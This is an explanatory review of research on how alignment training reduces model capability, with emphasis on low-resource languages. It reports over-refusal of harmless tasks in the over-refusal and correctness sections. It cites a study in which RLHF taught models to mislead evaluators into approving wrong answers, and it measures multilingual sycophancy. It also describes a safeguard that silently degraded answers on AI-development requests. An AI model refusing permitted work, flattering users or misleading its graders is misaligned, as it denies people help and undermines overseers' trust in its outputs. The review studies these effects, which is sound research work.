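# Capability loss from alignment in non-English languages and specialized fields

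## What does it mean for alignment to cost a model a capability?

Alignment training turns a language model from a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions, matches human preferences and declines harmful requests. It does this by changing the model's weights, the numbers that also store its other abilities, so the model sometimes gets worse at tasks it could do before. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports an early case at OpenAI. Human graders strongly preferred the InstructGPT models to GPT-3, the model InstructGPT was trained from, but the training lowered scores on reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text back in made these drops much smaller.

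The way alignment training works gives us reason to expect that capability losses will be larger, and developers less likely to notice them, in languages other than English and in specialized fields such as medicine, law and security.

### How the training works

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of programming, but it may well continue a question with more questions, because pages that contain one question often contain others.

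In the next step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example responses and train the model to reproduce them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step and hired about 40 contractors to write and judge responses.

Preference tuning works from judgments of which response is better. In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from the rankings to give any answer a score. The language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

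maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where x is a prompt, y an answer that the model π writes, and r(x, y) the reward model's score, averaged over prompts and answers. The starting model, usually the one that came out of SFT, is π_ref. The KL divergence measures how differently the two models spread their probability over possible answers, and is zero when they agree exactly. The number β sets the price of moving away. With a high β the model hardly changes; with a low one it chases the score. Developers want the penalty because a reward model is only reliable on answers like those it learned from, and because without it the model can collapse onto a few high-scoring phrasings.

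Rafailov and colleagues' own contribution, direct preference optimization (DPO), reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. They showed that under the best solution to the formula above, an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to one prompt that term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly on pairs of a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

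−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, says DPO's main drawback is that it can learn only from preference data, while reinforcement learning can use any reward, including a program's check that an answer is correct.

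Both methods apply the reward and the penalty only to prompts x from the training set. If none of those prompts is in Swahili or about tax law, neither term measures how training changes the model's answers on such prompts.

### Why look beyond English and general chat

The training sets are mostly in English, and that English favors American usage. Over 96% of Ouyang and colleagues' data was English. Three years later, *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two leading open SFT collections and found that Tulu was 95% English and SmolTalk 99%. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) covers 21 public post-training datasets, in which 76% of the words and spellings that vary by country take their American form.

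"General chat" is a less accurate description than it used to be. Math makes up 36% of Tulu and coding 15%, and even SmolTalk, which was meant to produce a good conversationalist, is 23% math and 13% coding. Medicine, law and finance are not among Tulu's seven domains, though "knowledge" presumably includes some of each. Preference data have broadened as well. *mR3* (2025), a paper on multilingual reward models, uses a set of user votes from the public site Chatbot Arena that spans 126 languages and is 52% English. Polish, Russian and Chinese make up another 22%, leaving about a quarter for the other 122 languages. Large developers mostly keep their own mixtures secret, so these figures describe only open datasets.

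Broader data would not be enough if the graders could not judge it. Ouyang and colleagues' graders agreed with one another about 73% of the time, largely on everyday English tasks. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that people judge difficult work badly even with full information and plenty of time, and that this is a fundamental limit of the method. The reward model then learns which answers people approve of, and those are not always correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this directly. For question answering, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. After RLHF, the model's answers were correct no more often, but these evaluators approved more of them, including more of the wrong ones. Similar evaluators would presumably do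 worse with a drug interaction or a contract in Amharic. Programs can check many results in math and code, which offers a way around the problem there, but it is much harder to see how to check a discharge letter automatically.

Training on English chat also affects the rest of the model, because tasks share weights. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a small model, OpenLLaMA-3B, to be helpful and harmless. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense reasoning first improved and then declined. They argue that different tasks use common features, especially in the network's lower layers. They got the best balance between reward and forgetting from model merging, in this case a plain average of the weights from before and after training.

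The more training on a new task changes a model's outputs, the more it seems to damage the model's other abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting on those benchmarks. SFT caused a large divergence and a lot of forgetting, while reinforcement learning reached similar skill on the new task with very little forgetting.

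The β penalty does not explain that result, because Shenfeld and colleagues had left it out. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, likewise found that dropping the penalty changed little, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. Their evidence suggests that the protection comes from on-policy training, in which the model learns from responses it has generated itself, so each update stays near what it already does. Both teams trained for single tasks with a clear measure of success, and neither trained for harmlessness. Their results are therefore better evidence about the mechanism than about how much capability a commercial assistant loses to alignment.

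### Skill that is gone and skill that goes unused

Lost skill is a drop in the quality of a model's output when it attempts the task. Withheld skill is ability the model still has but does not use because it refuses or waters down the answer. An external safeguard is a separate filter that blocks or reroutes requests without changing the model's weights.

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for both lost and suppressed capabilities. Lin and colleagues treat it as a kind of forgetting, in which the model loses a skill. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical handbook, uses the term only for knowledge that alignment has suppressed but not erased. Two figures for the tax may therefore measure different things.

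Suppose a base model answers every question on a test and gets 70% right. After alignment, it answers 80% of the questions, refuses the rest, and gets 68% of its answers right. Its score is now 54.4% (0.80 × 68), a fall of 15.6 points. Refusal accounts for 14 of those points, because the aligned model refuses a fifth of the questions and the base model would have got 70% of those right (0.20 × 70). Lost skill accounts for the other 1.6, a two-point drop in accuracy on the 80% of questions the model still answers (0.80 × 2). Treating the whole fall as lost skill would overstate that loss almost tenfold.

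The split assumes that the refused questions were, for the base model, as hard as all the others. Nothing guarantees this. Safety tuning, the part of alignment training that deals with harmful requests, teaches a model to refuse what looks dangerous, and dangerous-looking questions may well be harder or easier than average. The same overall scores then divide differently:

| Base model's accuracy on the refused questions | Points lost through refusal | Points lost through skill |
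|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5.6 |
| 70% | 14 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 18 | −2.4 (a gain) |

So a tester needs the base model's results on each question, not just the average. Hedging makes lost skill even harder to measure, because a grader who marks a vague, heavily qualified answer wrong counts withheld skill as lost.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that the tax is entirely an artifact. When a benchmark counts refusals as safety, refusing more necessarily raises the safety score and lowers the competence score. That seems right about the 14 points, but it does not apply to the 1.6.

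Testers can sample an aligned model several times to find out whether it could have answered a question. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) counts a question as solvable if the model gets it right in more than half of its attempts. By that measure, Qwen3-32B refused a solvable question in 3.4% of cases and answered an unsolvable one in 20%, so overconfidence was much the bigger problem on those questions. This method can't show whether a model is able to answer a question it refuses every time. For such questions, the handbook advises rewording the request or adding a few worked examples. If the ability comes back, the model had not lost it. The handbook also says that if the base model succeeds and the tuned one fails completely, this is a sign that the skill was erased, but blanket refusal would produce the same pattern. Failure to bring the skill back through prompting is also weak evidence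 that it was erased, because the tester may not have found the right prompt.

A filter and a trained refusal look much alike to users, but developers can remove them separately. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two access tiers for approved security defenders, one of which switches off the system-level filters around the model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, the model still refuses some requests without those filters, such as attack tests on live systems. Those refusals presumably come from its training.

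Safety filters can also make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic's safety classifiers may send a flagged message for Claude Fable 5 to another model, so a tester may be grading an answer that Fable didn't write. That switch is visible to the user, but another safeguard was initially hidden. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a passage about it from the model's system card, the document that describes its testing and safeguards. When a user asked for help developing frontier language models, safeguards would limit the model's effectiveness without notifying the user. An outside tester who encountered this would have seen a model that was bad at the task. Willison also recorded that Anthropic apologized after an outcry and made the intervention visible.

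### What a fair comparison needs

To show that alignment caused a loss, researchers need to compare the same model before and after alignment, using the same questions and scoring. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the pretrained model's score minus the safety-trained model's score. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the reference model's score instead. In preference tuning, the reference model has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

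Alignment can appear to lower or raise a capability depending on which earlier version of the model is the baseline. In Djuhera and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B solved 35% of a set of Python problems as a base model and 59% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Tulu. If preference tuning then lowered the score by five percentage points, that would be a five-point loss from the SFT model but a 19-point gain over the base model.

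Not all of such a gain is new skill, either. Base models are poor at working out what to do from a bare instruction. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that their models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF when the test prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it contained a few. A few examples apparently gave the base model much of the benefit of RLHF. Smaller models in the same experiments did worse after RLHF on a wide range of tests, which is a reason for caution about any gain or loss measured in a small model.

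Strict scoring can make a model appear to have lost a capability it still has. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) tuned a 4-billion-parameter model with a variant of DPO and tested it on extracting details from synthetic passages written in the style of company filings. Partway through training, its accuracy was 62% under strict matching. Many of the answers marked wrong were like "1" where the key had "Item 1", and when Yuan allowed for this, accuracy was 99%. Even with the same lenient scoring, the model finished 30 points below where it had started on a task of sorting queries into five categories.

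Comparing a company's base model with its finished version may not show which part of the training caused a loss. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) compared base and finished versions of six model families on grammar in 101 languages. Their main test checked which of two sentences a model rated more probable, so refusals could not affect the result. For Google's Gemma 4 (31B), 14.5% of the items went from right to wrong and 2.9% from wrong to right, a net fall of 11.6 points. The training between the two versions may have done harm, but the ratings may also have changed because only the finished models saw each sentence wrapped in a chat format. None of the developers documents its training recipe, so the comparison can't show which part was responsible. Chen and Jumelet note that isolating it would require applying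 different recipes to the same base model.

Many studies compare only finished assistants, either one company's with another's or a single assistant in English and in Thai, without testing the models before alignment. These comparisons can help a buyer choose, but they don't show whether alignment caused a gap. An assistant that does poorly in Thai may never have been good at it. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated the mix of languages in each model's pretraining data from random text the model generated. The share of English was far higher than in CommonCrawl, a large public archive of the web. Such models also do markedly worse on grade-school math problems in other languages than on the English originals, though some of that difference may come from translationese, the traces that English leaves in translated questions.

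## Does alignment training lower a model's skill in other languages?

The first losses researchers measured were in translation. After RLHF, InstructGPT was worse than GPT-3 at translating French into English, and Lin and colleagues later found the same decline in OpenLLaMA-3B. These results suggest some damage to the models' ability to read French or to their habit of translating. Neither test measured how well the models wrote in French, because all the output was in English.

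### Early losses in translation

Lin and colleagues tested OpenLLaMA-3B after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference tuning, so the loss between the two tests came from preference tuning. In each round of that tuning, the model generated 32 answers to each prompt, a reward model selected the best one, and the team trained the model on the selected answers.

Lin and colleagues also tried InstructGPT's remedy of mixing pretraining text into alignment training. It did worse than model merging on translation, even with four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. They suspect the sample of pretraining text was still too small. It covered well under 1% of the model's original pretraining data, so some abilities may hardly have appeared in it.

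Two larger models, both called Zephyr and both tuned with DPO, give some idea of the size of the effect. Merging each model with its earlier version raised its French-to-English BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. One model's score rose from 36.6 to 37.2 and the other's from 38.1 to 38.7, gains that few readers would notice.

Even in these early models, translation scores could fall without making the model less useful to people who write in other languages. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although its training data contained very few such instructions. GPT-3 could do these tasks too, but needed more careful prompting.

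### Training in the low-resource languages themselves

If English data is the problem, the obvious remedy to try is data in the other languages. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) machine-translated HH-RLHF, a public collection of English conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful reply. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on the resulting data, first with SFT and then with RLHF. Five of the languages were high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five were low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh, a form of Mongolian).

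The test consisted of harmful requests. The team translated each reply back into English, and GPT-4 sorted the replies into harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant text. Harmful answers and refusals both count as relevant. The harmful rate is the share of relevant replies that were harmful. The on-topic rate is the share of all replies that were relevant, which roughly measures whether the model understood the request.

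| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | On topic, high-resource | On topic, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| After SFT on translated data | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| After SFT and RLHF on translated data | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

In the table, only the on-topic rate in the low-resource languages after RLHF was worse than the base model's, and it was just 1.2 points lower, which is close to no change. More strikingly, the training achieved little. SFT cut the harmful rate by 20 points in the high-resource languages and by about 10 in the others, and RLHF then undid most of the improvement in the low-resource group. This was partly because the reward model barely distinguished good answers from bad ones in those languages.

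I would not lean too heavily on the exact figures for the low-resource group.

For Kamba, a program translated both the prompt and the model's reply, and a garbled translation looks much like an irrelevant answer. Shen and colleagues name this translation noise as a limitation. Their training data also covered only safety and ethics, so a model could learn little from it about following ordinary instructions in any language.

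### Preference tuning in English only

Most developers tune mainly on English, a simpler approach than Shen and colleagues took. To test how this affects other languages, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, started from Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model from Cohere. Aya had been through SFT in 23 languages but had never had preference tuning, which makes the effect of preference tuning unusually easy to isolate.

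The team tuned Aya on 50,000 English prompts, once with DPO and once with RLOO, an on-policy form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each tuned model's answers with the original Aya's on 200 open-ended prompts per language. Ties were possible, so the useful figure is wins minus losses.

In the 22 languages left out of training, the DPO model won 42.9% of comparisons and lost 40.9%, while the RLOO model won 46.3% and lost 39.3%. English-only tuning therefore did not hurt average performance in these languages, and RLOO improved it slightly. The gains were larger on a second task, summarizing news articles in 15 languages, where the RLOO model won 58.0% and lost 35.8%.

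The RLOO model improved much more when the training set, still 50,000 prompts, was divided equally among English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. In the 18 languages still left out, it won 54.9% of comparisons and lost 35.5%. The DPO model hardly benefited, winning 43.3% and losing 39.5%.

A win here means GPT-4 Turbo judged the answer better, and such judges tend to pick longer answers. On the summarizing task, the best DPO model's summaries averaged 234 tokens, compared with 138 for the original model and 171 for the best RLOO model. DPO's two-point margin in the untrained languages could easily come from length alone.

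Dang and colleagues also ran ordinary benchmarks, but on models they had tuned in all 23 languages. The average score on a multilingual knowledge test stayed within 0.3 points of the original model's 48.2%. The average grade-school math score fell from 36.6% to 36.1% with DPO and 35.1% with RLOO. Math scores in some languages changed more. Spanish fell from 45.2% to 38.4% with RLOO, while Chinese rose slightly. These results suggest that multilingual tuning reduces skill slightly, but they don't show how English-only tuning affects knowledge.

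### Teaching refusals in 12 European languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment so far, which compares English-only training with three alternatives. It introduces a dataset, RefusEU, that pairs each harmful question with a refusal, which the model should prefer, and an answer that complies, which it should avoid. The questions cover 14 kinds of harm, from fraud to weapons. Six of the languages are classed as high-resource (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). "Low-resource" is a relative term here, since there is vastly more text in Polish than in Kamba.

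The researchers used DPO on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They chose versions from which other developers had already removed refusals, so that any safe behavior afterwards would come from the new training. The experiment tests refusal training alone, because the team did not mix in examples of ordinary, helpful answers as a commercial developer would.

The study compared four training mixes and tested each model on 1,400 new harmful questions per language. Two safety classifiers judged the answers, and GPT-4o-mini decided where they disagreed. The table gives the percentage of questions that drew a harmful answer, first averaged across high-resource languages, then across low-resource ones.

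| Training mix | Examples | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 59.8 / 59.0 | 67.2 / 68.7 |
| Balanced, all 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1 / 6.0 | 0.2 / 0.8 |
| High-resource only | 17,334 | 2.6 / 3.8 | 0.6 / 5.2 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 / 3.3 | 1.2 / 9.1 |
| No English | 31,779 | 1.4 / 2.9 | 1.2 / 2.9 |

Every training mix removed most of the harmful answers in every language. After English-only training, however, the 70B model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian questions and 13.5% of the Slovak ones, compared with almost none in English. The balanced mix reduced the Slovenian and Slovak rates to below 1.5%.

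The 8B results are harder to interpret. According to the paper's text, the balanced mix is the safest at both sizes, but in its results table that mix is the least safe of the four at 8B. English-only training also protected the low-resource languages better in the small model than in the large one, the opposite of what one would expect.

The balanced mix has twelve times as many examples as the English-only mix, so some of the difference in their results may come from the amount of training rather than the languages used.

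### Answers in the wrong language

The small model's surprising safety may be linked to its replying less often in the user's language. Before the new training, the 8B model replied in the language of the question 97% of the time in high-resource languages and 84% of the time in low-resource ones. After English-only training, those figures fell to 87% and 49%. The drop was largest in Slovak, from 74% to 23%. If the model was refusing Slovak prompts in English, it would look safe in Slovak without having learned to refuse in Slovak.

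Training in more languages did not reliably fix this. With the balanced mix, the 8B model answered in the right language for 70% of questions in low-resource languages, but for French the rate fell from 98% to 22%, even though French had as many training examples as every other language. Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. The model trained only on German refusals answered just 17% of the German questions in German, so the language of the examples can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps DPO made refusals more likely in general, and the small model produced whichever refusal was already most probable.

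The larger 70B model almost always stayed in the right language, except in Italian with the balanced mix, where it did so 86% of the time. Its size is the obvious reason, but the training data may have helped too. An ordinary Llama 3.1 70B wrote the refusals in the dataset, so the larger model was learning from text similar to its own.

All of these figures describe replies to harmful questions. A refusal in English is inconvenient for a Slovak speaker, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to write Slovak. Some finished models routinely refuse in English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the safest public model tested, replied in the user's language only about one time in ten when the question wasn't in English. It nearly always gave the same short English apology.

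### Knowledge, fluency and correctness

To measure any loss of performance in ordinary use after the training, Krasnodębska and colleagues first ran Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It covers nine of the twelve languages, all but Slovak, Slovenian and Latvian. The team also tested Chinese and Korean, which were not used in the training.

Scores barely changed after training. In the low-resource languages, the 8B model scored 46.5% before training and between 46.2% and 46.5% afterwards, while the 70B model went from 68.5% to between 68.2% and 68.5%. The largest fall in any language was 0.7 points, for the 70B model in Lithuanian. English-only training was no worse than the others. Meta's original 8B model, with its refusals intact, had scored 1.2 points higher in the low-resource languages than the version the team started from, a larger difference than any fall from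 the new training.

A multiple-choice test only asks the model to pick an option, though, and a model can do that well while writing badly. For writing, the researchers used 50 everyday prompts per language, such as rephrasing a sentence, giving an opinion or making a polite request. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each reply from 1 to 5 for fluency and for correctness, meaning whether the reply did what the prompt asked. These are the 70B model's results:

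| Training mix | Fluency, high-resource | Fluency, low-resource | Correctness, high-resource | Correctness, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.36 | 4.01 | 4.53 | 4.15 |
| Balanced | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.32 | 3.31 |
| High-resource only | 4.74 | 4.68 | 3.95 | 3.55 |
| English only | 4.65 | 4.46 | 4.72 | 3.48 |
| No English | 4.91 | 3.49 | 4.17 | 3.71 |

(Two of the low-resource fluency averages printed in the paper do not match its scores for individual languages. The table uses the averages that those scores imply.)

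Fluency mostly went up. Correctness in the low-resource languages fell with every mix, by between 0.4 and 0.8 points. It fell more than in the high-resource languages, though only slightly more with the high-resource mix. The balanced mix, which had made the 70B model safest, lowered low-resource correctness the most. Latvian dropped from 4.04 to 2.58 and Lithuanian from 4.04 to 2.76.

Over-refusal would explain why the model wrote more fluently and knew as much as before, yet did worse at rephrasing sentences. The training had shown it only refusals, and a well-written Latvian refusal of a harmless request would score high on fluency and low on correctness. If so, much of the drop would come from the model refusing tasks it could still do. The published scores do not separate refusals from poor attempts, so the model may also have lost some skill.

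The 8B scores for writing are less trustworthy. In the low-resource languages, the starting model's scores for fluency and correctness are identical to two decimal places, so one set may be a copying error. The paper's text describes a fall in fluency in these languages, but its table shows a rise with three of the four mixes. The fall in correctness looks more secure because it does not depend on the doubtful numbers. Meta's original 8B model averaged 2.67 in the low-resource languages, and the four trained models scored between 1.14 and 1.71. In the 70B table, the English-only fluency scores for German, Italian and Spanish also match the correctness scores, which casts doubt on the apparent gain in correctness in high-resource languages.

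Another test suggests that the small model was already weak in these languages before the team trained it. The team used a translation model to translate each task into English and each reply back into the original language. In the low-resource languages, this improved the scores of the 8B models, including Meta's original version. It made little difference to the 70B models.

### Gains that favor some languages

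Alignment mostly preserves knowledge scores, but it can reduce correctness, with the largest drops in low-resource languages. In a third outcome, every language improves, but some improve much more than others.

Meta's chat version of Llama 2 is the clearest case. Its on-topic rate was 58 points higher than the base model's in the high-resource languages that Shen and colleagues tested, but only 12 points higher in the low-resource ones, so the gap between the two groups grew from 8 points to 54. The chat model is no worse for a Hausa speaker than the base model, but it is a far worse assistant for them than for an English speaker, and most of that difference appeared after pretraining. Meta did not disclose which languages its safety training covered, so it is unclear how much of the gap more varied data would have closed.

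The training method seems to affect how evenly gains spread across languages. When Dang and colleagues tuned Aya with DPO on English alone, wins exceeded losses by 18.5 points in English and by 2.0 in the other languages. With RLOO, the margins were 9.0 in English and 7.3 in the others. The English figures come from only 200 prompts, so chance could shift each by about 13 points either way, and the contrast is suggestive at best.

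Equal amounts of data did not guarantee equal gains either. In the team's largest DPO run, each of the 23 languages had 10,000 prompts. English scored 26.5 points ahead of the original model and Hindi 25.5, but Russian gained only 1 point and Spanish fell 10.5 points behind. Spanish has plenty of text, so a language's resources do not fully predict how alignment will affect it. With RLOO on the same prompts, all 23 languages improved, from 7 points in French to 36 in Hindi.

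## Why does alignment carry over to some languages better than others?

Researchers have proposed three causes: reward models that score text in some languages inaccurately, internal representations that separate harmful from harmless text less clearly outside English, and tokenizers that break some languages into many small pieces. The evidence is strongest for the first, at least in languages with very little text.

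### Reward models that can't tell good answers from bad

Preference tuning can only teach what the reward model can detect, which may be nothing in some languages. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, puts reward-model accuracy in low-resource languages at 49–50%. Accuracy here is the share of answer pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher, so guessing would achieve 50%.

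If each of 100 pairs moves the language model by the same amount and the reward model ranks 65 of them correctly, training pushes towards the better answer 65 times and towards the worse one 35 times, a net 30 pushes in the right direction. At 50% accuracy the pushes cancel, even with 10,000 pairs. The language model still changes, but towards whatever else the reward model scores highly, such as length.

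In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) give an example from Bodo, a language of northeast India. They translated a question about hotwiring cars, along with a safe and an unsafe answer, and scored the answers with a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The safe answer scored higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it scored −3.64 and the unsafe one −2.45. Under the logistic function, this gap of 1.19 means the model in effect assigned a 77% probability to the unsafe answer being better.

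The 49–50% figure comes from the RLHF experiment by Shen and colleagues, and Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that it needs replication. The reward model in that experiment was right 63.3% of the time in the high-resource languages and 49.4% in the low-resource ones. A variant with extra contrastive training reached 65.9% and 49.9%. The experiment covered one 7-billion-parameter base model and five low-resource languages, so the position paper goes too far in claiming that the failure occurs regardless of scale.

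Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on 86,000 preference pairs, either in English or in machine translations into Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese. They then tested the models on a translated version of RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. In every language, the English-trained models scored higher than those trained in the language itself, by 2.6 to 6.0 points on average.

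The advantage varied by task. The English-trained reward models were 17 and 27 points ahead on Chinese reasoning problems but 11 and 14 points behind on Chinese chat. Translation may have garbled the code and math in the Chinese training pairs, which would make English training look better than it is. When the team used the English-trained reward models to choose training pairs for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the tuned model improved in all four languages and performed at least as well as it did with pairs chosen using a reward model trained in the target language.

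The two results cover different languages, and *M-RewardBench* provides context for both. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark by translating RewardBench into 23 languages, and they tested more than 20 models on it.

| Study | Languages | Reward-model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu, Halh | 49–50% |
| Shen and colleagues | English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese, French | 63–66% |
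| Hong and colleagues, trained on English | Spanish, Italian, Korean, Chinese | 70–79% |
| Gureja and colleagues, average of all models | 23 languages | 63% (Arabic) to 69% (Portuguese) |

The test questions differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. M-RewardBench includes all four of Hong and colleagues' languages but none of the five in which Shen and colleagues' reward model failed, and it classes all its languages as high- or mid-resource. English preferences can therefore transfer well to Korean even though a reward model performs at about chance in Kamba. Shen and colleagues also used an older base model, Llama 2, but the Bodo example suggests that newer models have the problem too.

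How much scores on M-RewardBench vary by language depends heavily on the reward model. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to act as a judge, scored between 82% and 85% in every language, while the classifier Tülu 2.5 13B ranged from 75% in Portuguese to 56% in Hindi. Scores have since risen. The best *mR3* model averages 85% across several preference benchmarks, including M-RewardBench, and *CroCo* (2026), a paper on multilingual preference tuning, reports that two recent models beat the original baselines.

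Evaluators can also score some languages more generously than others, even when they rank answers accurately within each language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight evaluators the same answers in 23 languages and found that the evaluators gave higher scores to answers in lower-resource languages. On safety questions, one reward model correctly ranked 93% of pairs of answers in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But with the same cutoff score for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

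Whether this harms training depends on how developers use the scores. If every Ukrainian answer gets the same bonus, the bonus cancels out when training compares two Ukrainian answers to the same prompt, but not when developers keep all answers above a fixed score or when the model can raise its score by switching to Ukrainian.

### How clearly models separate harmful text

Another explanation is that a language model's internal representations of some languages are closer to its representations of English. If a model represents harmful Hindi text much as it represents harmful English text, refusals learned in English should also work in Hindi.

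Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, examined seven models in English, Hindi, Chinese and German. For each language, they fed in 2,500 toxic and 2,500 harmless sentences and recorded the activity of each model's final layer. They then reduced this activity to two dimensions and calculated how much of the variation lay between the toxic and harmless groups. In Llama 2 7B, alignment raised that share from 0.8% to 61.2% in English, a gain of 60 points. The gains were 27 points in German, 20 in Hindi and 10 in Chinese.

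Two dimensions captured only about half of the variation in the English data, so Verma and Bharadwaj repeated the analysis with ten. They measured separation with the Bhattacharyya distance, which grows as two groups overlap less, and the silhouette score, which is high when points lie close to their own group and far from the other. Separation again increased most in English. In Hindi, some models separated the two groups less clearly after alignment than before.

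This shows that alignment changes models unevenly, but it is weaker evidence about why. Chinese gained less than Hindi in Llama 2, although far more Chinese text is available, so data volume can't explain the order. Each language also had its own set of sentences, and some sets may have been easier to separate. The study didn't test whether clearer separation led to more refusals. All three non-English languages are medium-resource, so the results don't show what happens in lower-resource languages such as Hausa or Bodo.

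Hong and colleagues offer a related explanation for why English works so well as a training language. They ran the same passages in five languages through each reward model and measured how far the internal representations had collapsed into a single direction. English-trained models stayed closest to the original model, and Korean-trained ones collapsed most. Their results suggest that pulling languages together discards distinctions the model learned in pretraining rather than helping transfer, but they tested only two base models, so this explanation is tentative.

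### Languages that break into more tokens

Tokenizers give common English words their own token but may split a word in another script into many pieces. Tokenizer fertility is the average number of tokens per word. If a tokenizer turns 100 English words into 130 tokens and 100 Odia words into 900, its fertility is 1.3 for English and 9 for Odia. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) notes that ChatGPT needs many more tokens for the same content in non-Latin scripts, which makes it slower and more expensive to use. Alignment may also suffer if the pieces carry so little meaning that the model fails to recognize a request it should decline.

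*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked for such an effect in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. In one prompt, the user plans to evade taxes and asks the model to agree that taxation is theft. The researchers wrote one reply that agreed and one that did not, then checked which one the model gave a higher probability per token. They did this for 33 topics in 38 languages, including five "zero-shot" languages that are almost absent from instruction tuning: Assamese, Odia, Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The table shows how often each model favored the agreeing reply.

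| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, sycophancy rose with fertility, the average number of tokens per word. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, which Shah and colleagues describe as having tokenizers suited to Indian scripts, did about as well in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones. Both models also had more training data in those languages, and either advantage could have produced the result, so Shah and colleagues overstate the finding when they call it causal evidence that alignment depends on vocabulary.

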